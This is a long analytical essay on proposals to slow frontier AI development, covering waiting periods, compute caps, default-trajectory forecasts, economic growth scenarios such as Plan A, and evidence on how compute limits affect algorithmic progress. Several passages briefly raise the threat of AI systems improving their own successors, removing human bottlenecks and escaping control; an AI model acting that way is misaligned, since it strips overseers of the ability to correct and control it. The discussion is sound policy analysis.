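All these figures count only people who are alive now. In 2003, Bostrom showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count too and waiting makes extinction less likely. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set that perspective aside and might never return to it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for it.

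Delay may also mean less economic growth. In an August 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison asked whether slowing AI down was the bigger risk, since Amodei had talked about growth of 10% a year. If AI raised growth from 3% to 10%, starting a year late would leave the economy about 6% smaller from then on, and starting 90 days late about 1.6% smaller. Many economists doubt that growth will rise that much. Smith describes a public bet, with $425,000 at stake, in which those backing very fast growth are mostly AI researchers and those betting against it are mostly economists.

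Amodei accepts that delay does harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He wants to slow down anyway because he thinks the risks are serious. Semafor offers another reply, that today's AI could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies kept building data centres. That addresses much of the worry about growth but does less for someone with a disease that only a more capable AI could cure.

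### The limits the world already sets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects will arrive gradually even without a speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. They argue that a new capability has little economic effect until companies have built products with it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation.

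Narayanan extended the argument to AI development itself in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. They discuss how an AI agent that books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and few people want to test an agent that books the wrong flights.

Cotra worried that companies could avoid this limit by training AI on games, code and their own internal work. If those skills carried over to everything else, the AI could be very capable by the time outsiders saw it. Narayanan said several findings would count against his view or change his mind:

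- AI uses what it learned in games or simulations to do open-ended tasks in the real world.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general assistant that can send emails and book flights works well straight away.
- AI companies quickly give their own systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

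Cotra was less specific about what would change her mind. She said that AI might need billions of examples for each kind of job, and that this would be much safer, because harms would appear in small forms first and people could learn to deal with them. Evidence that skills transfer poorly would therefore make her less worried. Both wanted companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally, which would help settle the question.

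Since then, some evidence has supported Cotra. Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Commenting on the report in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They doubted that Google's project showed much originality. Its "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code. AI can also practise writing software without waiting for customers, so success there doesn't show that the same methods would work for weddings.

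In September, Narayanan argued that automating tasks doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task, such as deciding what comes next. On Anthropic's chart of automation, the highest level was still at 0%.

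He also warned that scientific progress can slow even as individual researchers become more productive. If researchers all use similar AI models, they may end up with similar ideas, and a company might not notice the loss until much later.

Cotra's best reply is that AI research inside a company doesn't have to wait for the rest of the world to adopt anything. Criminals don't have to wait either, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The natural speed limit is therefore a good reason to expect job losses to come more slowly than capability gains, but it is weak protection against an AI system that improves its successor or attacks computers.

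Narayanan has conceded part of this. He thinks human bottlenecks help people stay in control, and that full recursive self-improvement could remove those bottlenecks. He considers such self-improvement a much better target for regulation than compute thresholds. This brings him close to Amodei's fourth principle, though not to supporting a general slowdown. If he is right that people will remain necessary, a rule against removing them would place little burden on companies.

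Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial found that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He would first try to control the materials, for example by screening DNA orders. But he could accept "some version of a pause" if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't use an openly available model instead. Supporters of earlier limits would answer that governments need time to write such a rule, so one that waits for the trial might come too late.

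### Who would hold the power

Kapoor and Narayanan object to "extraordinary" government action for reasons that don't depend on how fast AI improves. They consider whether the government acts before anyone has shown the harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be.

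By this test, the speed limits differ widely. A waiting period that Congress passed would be precautionary, but it would go through the normal process and bind only the companies creating the risk. MIRI's draft treaty would stop researchers around the world from publishing ideas that might never harm anyone. An emergency order to stop training could have all three features.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about enforcement. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. The basic techniques for building AI, by contrast, are already public. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend on keeping AI from everyone who might misuse it. Supporters of an international deal reply that advanced chips are also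 scarce and hard to make. That scarcity makes large training runs easier to control, but it does little to restrict ideas that can be described in a short paper.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their own military projects, which would move AI away from public scrutiny. They might build a system of control that outlasts its purpose, or keep extending a short pause until it became permanent. Old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from reaching superintelligence soon, but the people deciding when to end the pause might be neither. Bostrom thinks a leading company that gives up some of its advantage, as Anthropic says it is doing, creates fewer of these dangers, partly because the pause ends once a competitor catches up.

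In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Opponents of speed limits can cite this as a warning about giving officials more power. Supporters can reply that officials evidently didn't need a pacing law to do this, and that a law with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain them. Both points are fair, but the supporters' reply works only if the law limits officials' existing powers as well as adding new ones.

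Mowshowitz accepts that controls on compute have real downsides, but objects to equating them with authoritarian rule and asks critics to suggest better ways to implement them. This position is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the next government will use the controls as their designers intended. Fixed end dates and rules simple enough for outsiders to check would do more to reassure someone who distrusts the government.

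Other critics expect speed limits to benefit the leading companies. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that "frontier" is "a word that sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and points out how quickly the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was promoting a $30 trillion market before its share sale.

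Whether a speed limit protects the leaders depends on its design. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier holds back the leaders and lets followers catch up. Calero's tax would exempt small companies. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same wait as everyone else, plus testing and paperwork that a large company could afford more easily, so it could struggle to overtake the leaders.

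Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its own 14-day waiting period, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected the proposed law to protect the company, or they may have thought the wait was too short to matter much.

The burden on open research varies just as much. Narayanan opposes using possible future dangers to justify restricting openly available models now. He thinks governments would lose legitimacy by doing so, and notes that even SB 1047, a fairly weak AI safety bill, provoked a large backlash. Cotra agrees that open models have great benefits because they let outsiders see what AI can do and let safety researchers study them freely. A waiting period for frontier companies would leave most of this work unaffected, and Plan A would make companies publish far more than they do now. The objection is much stronger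 against the treaty and the proposals for secrecy.

### What accelerationists expect from restrictions

Andreessen thinks society already restricts technology too much. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June conversation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation and policy choices. According to an episode of The a16z Show, his firm's podcast, productivity grew three times as fast in 1880 as it does today, and twice as fast in 1930. In the episode's account, governments then restricted nuclear power and other technologies, and progress stagnated nearly everywhere except chips and software.

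Andreessen made the June argument before Amodei's essays, so it concerns regulation in general. History gives some reason for caution, because rules tend to outlast the fears that inspired them. But productivity growth had already slowed considerably by 1930, before most of the restrictions he blames, and many other things changed over the same period. Nuclear power also supports the other side of the argument, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped turn the public against it. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to much harsher rules than a 90-day wait.

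Some people who want faster progress support pacing for a related reason. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This is the reply most likely to persuade an accelerationist, since it doesn't ask anyone to value speed less. But it depends on the prediction that haste would cause setbacks that delay progress more than the limits would.

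Andreessen has also said that change will take longer than enthusiasts or pessimists expect, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people, according to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). This weakens the case against short delays. If hospitals and businesses need years to make use of the AI they already have, they would lose little by getting the next model a few months later.

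Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, doubts that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz act on principle. He points out that when they explained their support for Trump in 2024, they complained at length that President Biden and some of his officials wouldn't meet with them. That is a reason to examine their lobbying, but it doesn't answer their argument about the costs of regulation.

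In 2026, economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract of Bostrom's paper in the post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Later that year, Cowen challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use, asking what they would buy or sell if disaster is likely.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the investment advice he has had from such people is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this might kill everyone. Only the first belief helps an investor decide what to buy, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. This answers Cowen's challenge, but it also means that a government can't use high share prices to judge whether a speed limit is worthwhile.

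## Slower than what? The dispute over the default trajectory

People who argue about slowing AI down often have different comparisons in mind. Anton Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), is sympathetic to pacing but complains that nobody knows what it means. Opponents therefore attack it for things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. The word "slowdown" is also ambiguous, since it can mean progress slower than today's or slower than a forecast.

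### One cap and two forecasts

Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year today and that a law caps growth at that rate. (These figures are invented, and the real growth rate is probably higher.) If growth would otherwise have risen to 100-fold a year, the cap halves progress measured in orders of magnitude (powers of ten), because it allows one a year instead of two. But anyone who compares this year's growth with last year's will see no change.

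If growth would have fallen to fivefold a year anyway, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, the cap does nothing. A politician could still point out that AI is improving more slowly than before and claim that the law is working.

A cap of 3 times would be an absolute slowdown in either case. The last two columns of the table show progress in orders of magnitude.

| Growth without the law | Cap | Growth with the law | Progress compared with the default | Progress compared with today |
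|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 10 times | half | the same |
| 5 times | 10 times | 5 times | the same | about 70% |
| 100 times | 3 times | 3 times | about a quarter | about half |
| 5 times | 3 times | 3 times | about two-thirds | about half |

The forecast also determines how much time the law seems to gain. If the cap is *c* times a year and the default is a higher rate, *d* times a year, then

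delay in reaching a total gain of *G* = log *G* ÷ log *c* − log *G* ÷ log *d*

If the law caps progress at 10 times a year, a millionfold gain takes six years. At a default rate of 100 times a year, the same gain would take three years, so the law delays it by three. At a default of 20, it would take 4.6 years, so the delay is only 1.4 years. If the default is 10 or less, the law causes no delay. Two experts could therefore agree on every clause of the law and still disagree about whether it delays AI by years or not at all, because they expect different default rates.

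An absolute slowdown seems easier to judge because people can at least try to measure today's rate, but they still have to choose which period to measure. Amodei dates AI's recent acceleration to roughly this summer. If a law held progress at a rate between the spring's and the autumn's, progress would be slower than in the autumn but faster than in the spring.

### A slowdown in which the economy nearly doubles every year

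Most of the 2026 proposals aim for a relative slowdown like Amodei's, under which progress "will still seem fast". MIRI's draft treaty is a clear exception. The AI Futures Project's strictest limits on research compute might be another, since they could cut capability research enough to bring progress below today's rate.

In the scenario for Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37, as Kokotajlo and his host discuss in the 80,000 Hours interview. The scenario's employment rate for 2027 is 62%. World GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year on average, according to a footnote that a reader quoted below the AI Futures Project's announcement. By 2031, according to the scenario, people would rank the period "dead last" in history for how much it felt like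 a slowdown.

This growth comes mainly from the number of AI workers. If AI became as good as the best human experts at every job and then stopped improving, companies could still double the number of AI workers once or twice a year by making more chips and robots, while the human population grows by about 1% a year. At first this would barely affect the economy because AI workers would do so little of the work. If they produced 1% of output and doubled that output every year, while everyone else's stayed the same, the economy would grow by 1% in the first year and by 56% in the eighth. In Plan A, governments find this growth so destabilising that they limit chips and robots to keep the economy from growing much faster than one doubling a year.

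In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects accelerationists such as Cowen and Andreessen to object to the plan. He replies that progress under it would still be much faster than they imagine. He offers Cowen triple-digit growth in the 2030s instead of double-digit growth, although the scenario's own figure is nearer 85%, and he offers Andreessen a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. This is a slowdown only compared with his extreme default, in which nanobots eat the solar system in 2033. He admits that if AI is merely going to produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter.

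Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, the next 20 years would bring as much change as the internet did, because people have barely begun to build products around existing models. He suspects that most people imagine only this much change when they think about AI progress, which would mean that their forecast for AI at full speed is roughly the same as his forecast for a complete halt.

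Plan A is an absolute slowdown if one measures capability instead of economic growth, which would be many times faster than it is now. Under the plan, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would take until around 2035 to rise from 169 to about 210, the level of AI that outperforms top experts. That is about 5 points a year, compared with about 14 recently. Kokotajlo's description of progress at a "historic pace" fits this, since he is comparing it with the past couple of decades, not the past two years.

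### Doubts about Plan A's figures

Other forecasters who take AI seriously expect much less growth. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled three scenarios in a working paper for Anthropic's research institute. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Plan A's economy grows more than five times as fast only two or three years later.

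One reader who largely endorses Plan A guessed that growth would be 30 to 60% a year, even with weaker restrictions than the plan proposes. Richard Ngo doubted that AI's abilities would carry over to so many kinds of work, or that businesses would adopt it so quickly. Another critic argued the opposite, that if millions of AIs matched the best human experts, they would produce superintelligence within a few years whatever the treaty said, making the slow path impossible.

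Factories could probably grow fast enough, at least in principle. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how fast a fully automated economy could grow using today's production methods. If factories kept their current hours, the economy could double in about 1.1 years, which is 84% growth a year and almost exactly Plan A's figure. If they ran around the clock, it could double in six months. These are maximum rates, though, and they assume that robots have already replaced the workers.

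Building those robots may be harder. In the scenario, the United States caps its robots at 80 million in 2032, and companies want more than the cap allows. According to Epoch AI, a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gear used in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is about 30 times current output. If the world reached it in 2027, output would then have to grow 2.5-fold every year to total 80 million robots by the end of 2032, and all of them would have to go to the United States.

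Output would be doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI suggests 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot, so Plan A's figure seems optimistic but not absurd. Some of its robots needn't look like people, and AI engineers might find a way around the shortage.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim thinks slower economic effects wouldn't change the plan's recommendations much. This seems right for the risk of losing control of AI, which could happen inside a company before the economy changed at all. But the plan also offers other countries a share of the new wealth in return for joining, and slower growth would leave less to share.

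### Forecasts that differ by decades

Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two or three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

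In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, assuming this happens by 2100.

| Forecaster | What AI can do | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Everything a human mind can | 2028 to 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | All AI research | end of 2028 |
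| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Outperform strong professionals in non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Panel's experts | Outperform strong professionals in non-physical jobs | 2050 |

The milestones differ, which accounts for some of the gap. The panel also answered in April and May, before the faster progress that Amodei described. Even so, whether Plan A would delay AI depends on the forecast it is compared with. Under the plan, AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, which is several years later than Kokotajlo expects without it but more than a decade earlier than the panel's median forecast.

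Economic forecasts vary just as much. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw "no sign of convergence" between economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, and people who think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. People who expect fast growth also disagree about how fast it will be. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists forecasts of 10 to 15% a year from Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 100% from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. On Epoch AI's podcast, one speaker predicted that a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 would seem insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI people.

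Forecasts can also change faster than laws. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the US think tank FAI, reports that in January 2026 the forecast from the AI Futures Project's model for fully automated coders was 2031. By August the project's members had median forecasts of 2027 to 2030 for its Automated Coder milestone, which is similar but not identical. A law based on the January forecast could have been out of date before anyone enforced it. In another example, a speaker on the podcast said it wouldn't be that surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. AI helped prove it in November 2026.

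Anthropic doesn't claim to know the default trajectory. It wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. A limit can still be useful despite this uncertainty, just as fire insurance is useful to people who haven't forecast a fire. But anyone who states a slowdown as a single number of years should say which forecast it assumes.

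### After a limit takes effect

Before a government adopts a limit, progress with and without it can only be forecast. Afterwards, people can observe progress under the limit, but not what would have happened without it. If 2029 passes without a disaster, supporters can say the limit worked, and opponents can say there was never any danger. If progress is slower than forecast, the limit may be responsible, or the forecast may have been wrong.

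Researchers could compare progress under the limit with progress in a country without one. However, Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so a US limit would slow Chinese companies too. If so, comparing the two countries would understate the limit's effect. Forecasters could also write down detailed predictions before the limit began, and embedded evaluators could check them against companies' internal records. This would make it harder to change forecasts afterwards. But if the limit prevented the conditions for an intelligence explosion, this method couldn't settle whether one would have happened without it.

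The choice of baseline also gives companies a chance to cheat. Suppose a company's effective compute grows 10 times a year, and the company offers to limit future growth to 20 times a year. The offer looks like restraint if the regulator accepts the company's forecast of 100 times, but like permission to speed up if the regulator expects growth to stay at 10 times. Companies know the most about their own research, and they have a commercial interest in which baseline the regulator chooses. A company can predict very fast progress to get a loose limit, or slow progress to avoid a limit altogether.

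Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. The default trajectory therefore depends partly on politics, and a forecaster has to decide whether "no speed limit" means no new rules at all or whatever rules governments would probably adopt instead.

Climate policy has had the same problem with "business as usual", a forecast of emissions without new measures. In its *First Nationally Determined Contribution* (2016), a pledge under the Paris Agreement, Indonesia promised to emit 29% less than business as usual in 2030. Its forecast was so high that the target, 2,034 million tonnes, was about 50% above the country's emissions in 2010. South Korea's 2015 pledge was a 37% cut from a forecast of 851 million tonnes. In 2020 its government replaced the forecast with a measurement, and pledged a 24.4% cut from actual emissions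 in 2017. Both targets come to about 536 million tonnes. A similar change would be harder in AI, which has no unit as widely accepted as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Häggström rejects the usual baseline. In his example, Anthropic's 14-day waits gain 84 days only if the alternative is to continue without them, and he points out that Anthropic could also abandon the project. He compares the situation to a car travelling through fog at a steady 90 km/h, where slowing to 85 is a small absolute slowdown. A relative slowdown is more like a driver who is about to accelerate to 180 promising to stay below 120. Häggström would presumably tell this driver to stop too, since a forecast of future speed matters much less to someone who thinks the present speed is already too dangerous.

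### Rules that don't need a forecast

A law that limited progress to half the default rate, measured in orders of magnitude, would be almost impossible to enforce, because companies and regulators would first have to agree on the default. It would also be weakest when progress was most dangerous, since it would allow 10-fold growth a year if the default were 100-fold, but 100-fold growth if the default were 10,000-fold.

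Most proposals avoid this problem. To check Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, an inspector mainly needs to know when a company finished training a model and when it began using the model for research. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when companies in a country, or around the world, develop AIs above a specified capability level. Such a rule can set a level and a date without mentioning the default trajectory.

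| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | Effect if progress would be slow | Effect if progress would be fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the default rate | What would have happened without the rule | Slows it further | May still leave it very fast |
| Fixed capability ceiling | The model's score | Begins late, if ever | Begins early |
| Ceiling that rises 7 points a year | The model's score and the date | Little or none | Large |
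| 90-day wait before research use | When training ended and research use began | Small | Larger |

A fixed ceiling doesn't depend on which forecast is right. Companies will reach it within a few years if Kokotajlo is right, but they may not reach it for decades if the panel's experts are. Either way, the rule needs a good test, and somebody has to decide what happens when companies reach the ceiling.

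Some people would let AI grow by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. One proposal on LessWrong calls for a "global central bank for AI" that would hold automation to between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. Its author thinks current progress is largely fine but worries that exponential growth will eventually make it too fast. At 0.6 points a year, AI would take 80 years to go from 2% of the economy to 50%. If its share doubled every year, it would take less than five years.

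The proposal favors economic measures over benchmarks because they would be harder for companies to manipulate and everyone understands them. But they could miss the danger that most worries supporters of speed limits. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before other people's. A company could therefore develop extremely capable AI for its own research while the rest of the economy hardly changed, and the central bank would see no reason to act.

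Whether growth counts as steady also depends on the unit. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily while effective compute has multiplied, so growth limited to 7 points a year would look steady on the index and exponential in effective compute.

Other rules apply only if progress becomes fast. Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Plan A's limit of about one economic doubling a year is another example, since it would not affect an economy growing by 3% a year. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology could accept such a rule easily, because they don't expect it ever to apply. They might still object to paying for the monitoring, or fear that officials would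 lower the threshold later. People who expect fast progress worry instead that AI might pass the threshold before anyone notices.

Choosing the limit under any of these rules still requires a forecast. A government choosing between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait needs some idea of how soon AI will become dangerous and what would be lost by waiting. Lifland's estimates of how long such waits would delay AI come from a forecasting model with its own default trajectory. Someone who assumes a slower default would expect a different delay and might care less about it.

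In his November essay, Amodei offers a different standard, that AI companies should "slow down enough" to get through the coming period safely. His September essay similarly asked for risk prevention to have time to keep up with capabilities. This standard compares AI progress with safety work instead of with a default. If making each new generation of models safe takes a year and companies can build one every three months, they are going four times too fast, whether they were about to speed up or slow down. It is hard to know when a model is safe enough, but researchers can at least try to measure this on existing models, which they can't do for a default that never happened.

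## Whether limits on compute and research would slow algorithms

Supporters of a cap on research compute assume that researchers with fewer chips will find better methods more slowly. MIRI's draft treaty also rests on the assumption that governments can slow algorithmic progress by banning some of the research. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody has measured the size of either effect, and the best estimates differ.

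### What a tenfold cut would do

A simple formula describes how progress might respond to compute:

pace of algorithmic progress = productivity × (research compute)^*a*

Productivity covers everything else, including the skill of the researchers and the quality of their AI tools. The value of the power *a* is disputed. If it is 1, halving research compute halves the pace of progress, but if it is close to 0, halving compute hardly changes the pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same formula to AI capability with a power of 0.5, so a company needs four times the compute to double its pace.

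The powers in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Power | Research compute cut to a half | Cut to a tenth | Cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times slower | 2 times slower | 4 times slower |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times slower | about 3 times slower | 10 times slower |
| 1 | 2 times slower | 10 times slower | 100 times slower |

In the earlier example of a company with a $40 billion compute budget, the invented cap halved research compute, which would slow progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares left about a twelfth for capability research, which would slow it by a factor of 2 to 12.

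Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the power at about 0.67. They reasoned that if a company spends its money well, the share it spends on compute shows how much compute contributes, and they guessed that compute takes 59 to 75% of research spending. At that power, a tenfold cut in compute makes research almost 5 times slower. One forecasting model, whose developers relied on interviews and surveys, assumes that ten times the compute for experiments yields only 2.5 times the research effort, a power of 0.4. Neither figure comes from observing research after an actual cut in compute.

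The table also compares progress only at a single moment. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company's compute quadruples every year. If the company pauses capability research for a year and then uses an eighth of its compute for that research instead of half, it has as much research compute as it would have had a year earlier. It can then follow the original path one year late.

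A company that worked at the lower share from the start would do at least as well. So in this model, a permanent cut to a quarter delays progress by at most a year, and a cut to a tenth by at most 20 months, whatever the power is. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would delay progress by about a year, which is close to this maximum for a company that now uses 60% of its compute for research. The delay could be far longer if research compute stopped growing, as it would under a fixed cap like Calero's.

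### Methods that work better at large scale

Limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress by making existing methods less useful, because some of them show their full benefit only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

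They began with a small Transformer and replaced modern components, such as the optimiser that adjusts the model during training, with older ones. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency on their own. Multiplied together, the individual gains come to 21.7 times, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, because the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and a few other techniques brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

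Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8 times to 29 times as they required better performance. They could explain much more of the gain by extending the trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
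| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

That leaves a gap of about 6.5 times, which better data or many small improvements might explain. If the trend is right, researchers limited to small training runs would lose much of the benefit of methods they already had. They might also overlook new methods, including any that help only modestly in small tests but greatly in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

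Their work also shows a problem with any rule that directly limits the rate of algorithmic progress. In one example, developers train the same type of Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a more ordinary Transformer. A regulator would have to choose the comparison, and companies would argue for the one that made their progress look slower.

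Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but far from conclusive. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

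*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports Gundlach and colleagues on the most capable models. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied. Better techniques had their largest effect below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A limit on training compute would therefore hold back the best models more than it would stop other developers from using little compute to match older ones.

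Past experience may overstate the effect of a permanent limit, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they expected to do huge runs. If a law ruled those out for years, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with small ones, as university laboratories already do.

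### If compute grows more slowly

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes successfully half the time. This doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that companies spent on research and training also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the two growth rates are proportional:

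growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. The model then predicts that AI able to do a month-long task with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. For 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later, after more years of slow compute growth. A law that slowed compute growth by the same amount would have the same effect in the model.

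Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. Their time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, and at similar rates in both families.

This test supports the link between training compute and longer tasks, but it doesn't show that algorithmic research depends on compute. The model assumes this by making compute the only input to that research, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. The results could change a lot if the model included AI researchers who needed fewer experiments, so the long delays are least certain in the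 case that most worries supporters of speed limits.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

Researchers developed many of the methods in today's models with little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half needed no more hardware than 8 H100 chips, and about half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

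| Innovation | What it does | Operations used | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | less than a tenth of one |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Runs part of a Transformer faster | 6 × 10²⁰ | about 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training across many chips | almost none | about 50 |

Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and train models with up to 10²² operations without approval. At least half the innovations on Barnett's list would have fitted within those limits. This strongly supports MIRI's view that controlling chips isn't enough and that governments would have to restrict research as well.

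The study probably understates how much compute the discoveries took. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failures and many of the larger tests that later showed a method was worth using. It also leaves out post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. However, researchers under a strict limit would waste less compute and could run the same chips for longer.

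Discoveries have also come to need more compute. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical discovery will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and those that need a significant number of operations will typically use about 10²⁴. A cap that would have stopped few past discoveries could then stop many more.

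Counting innovations equally is misleading too, because a few of them matter far more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips that were modest even by 2020 standards, so a cap strict enough to block half of Barnett's list would still have allowed the Transformer, the most important item on it.

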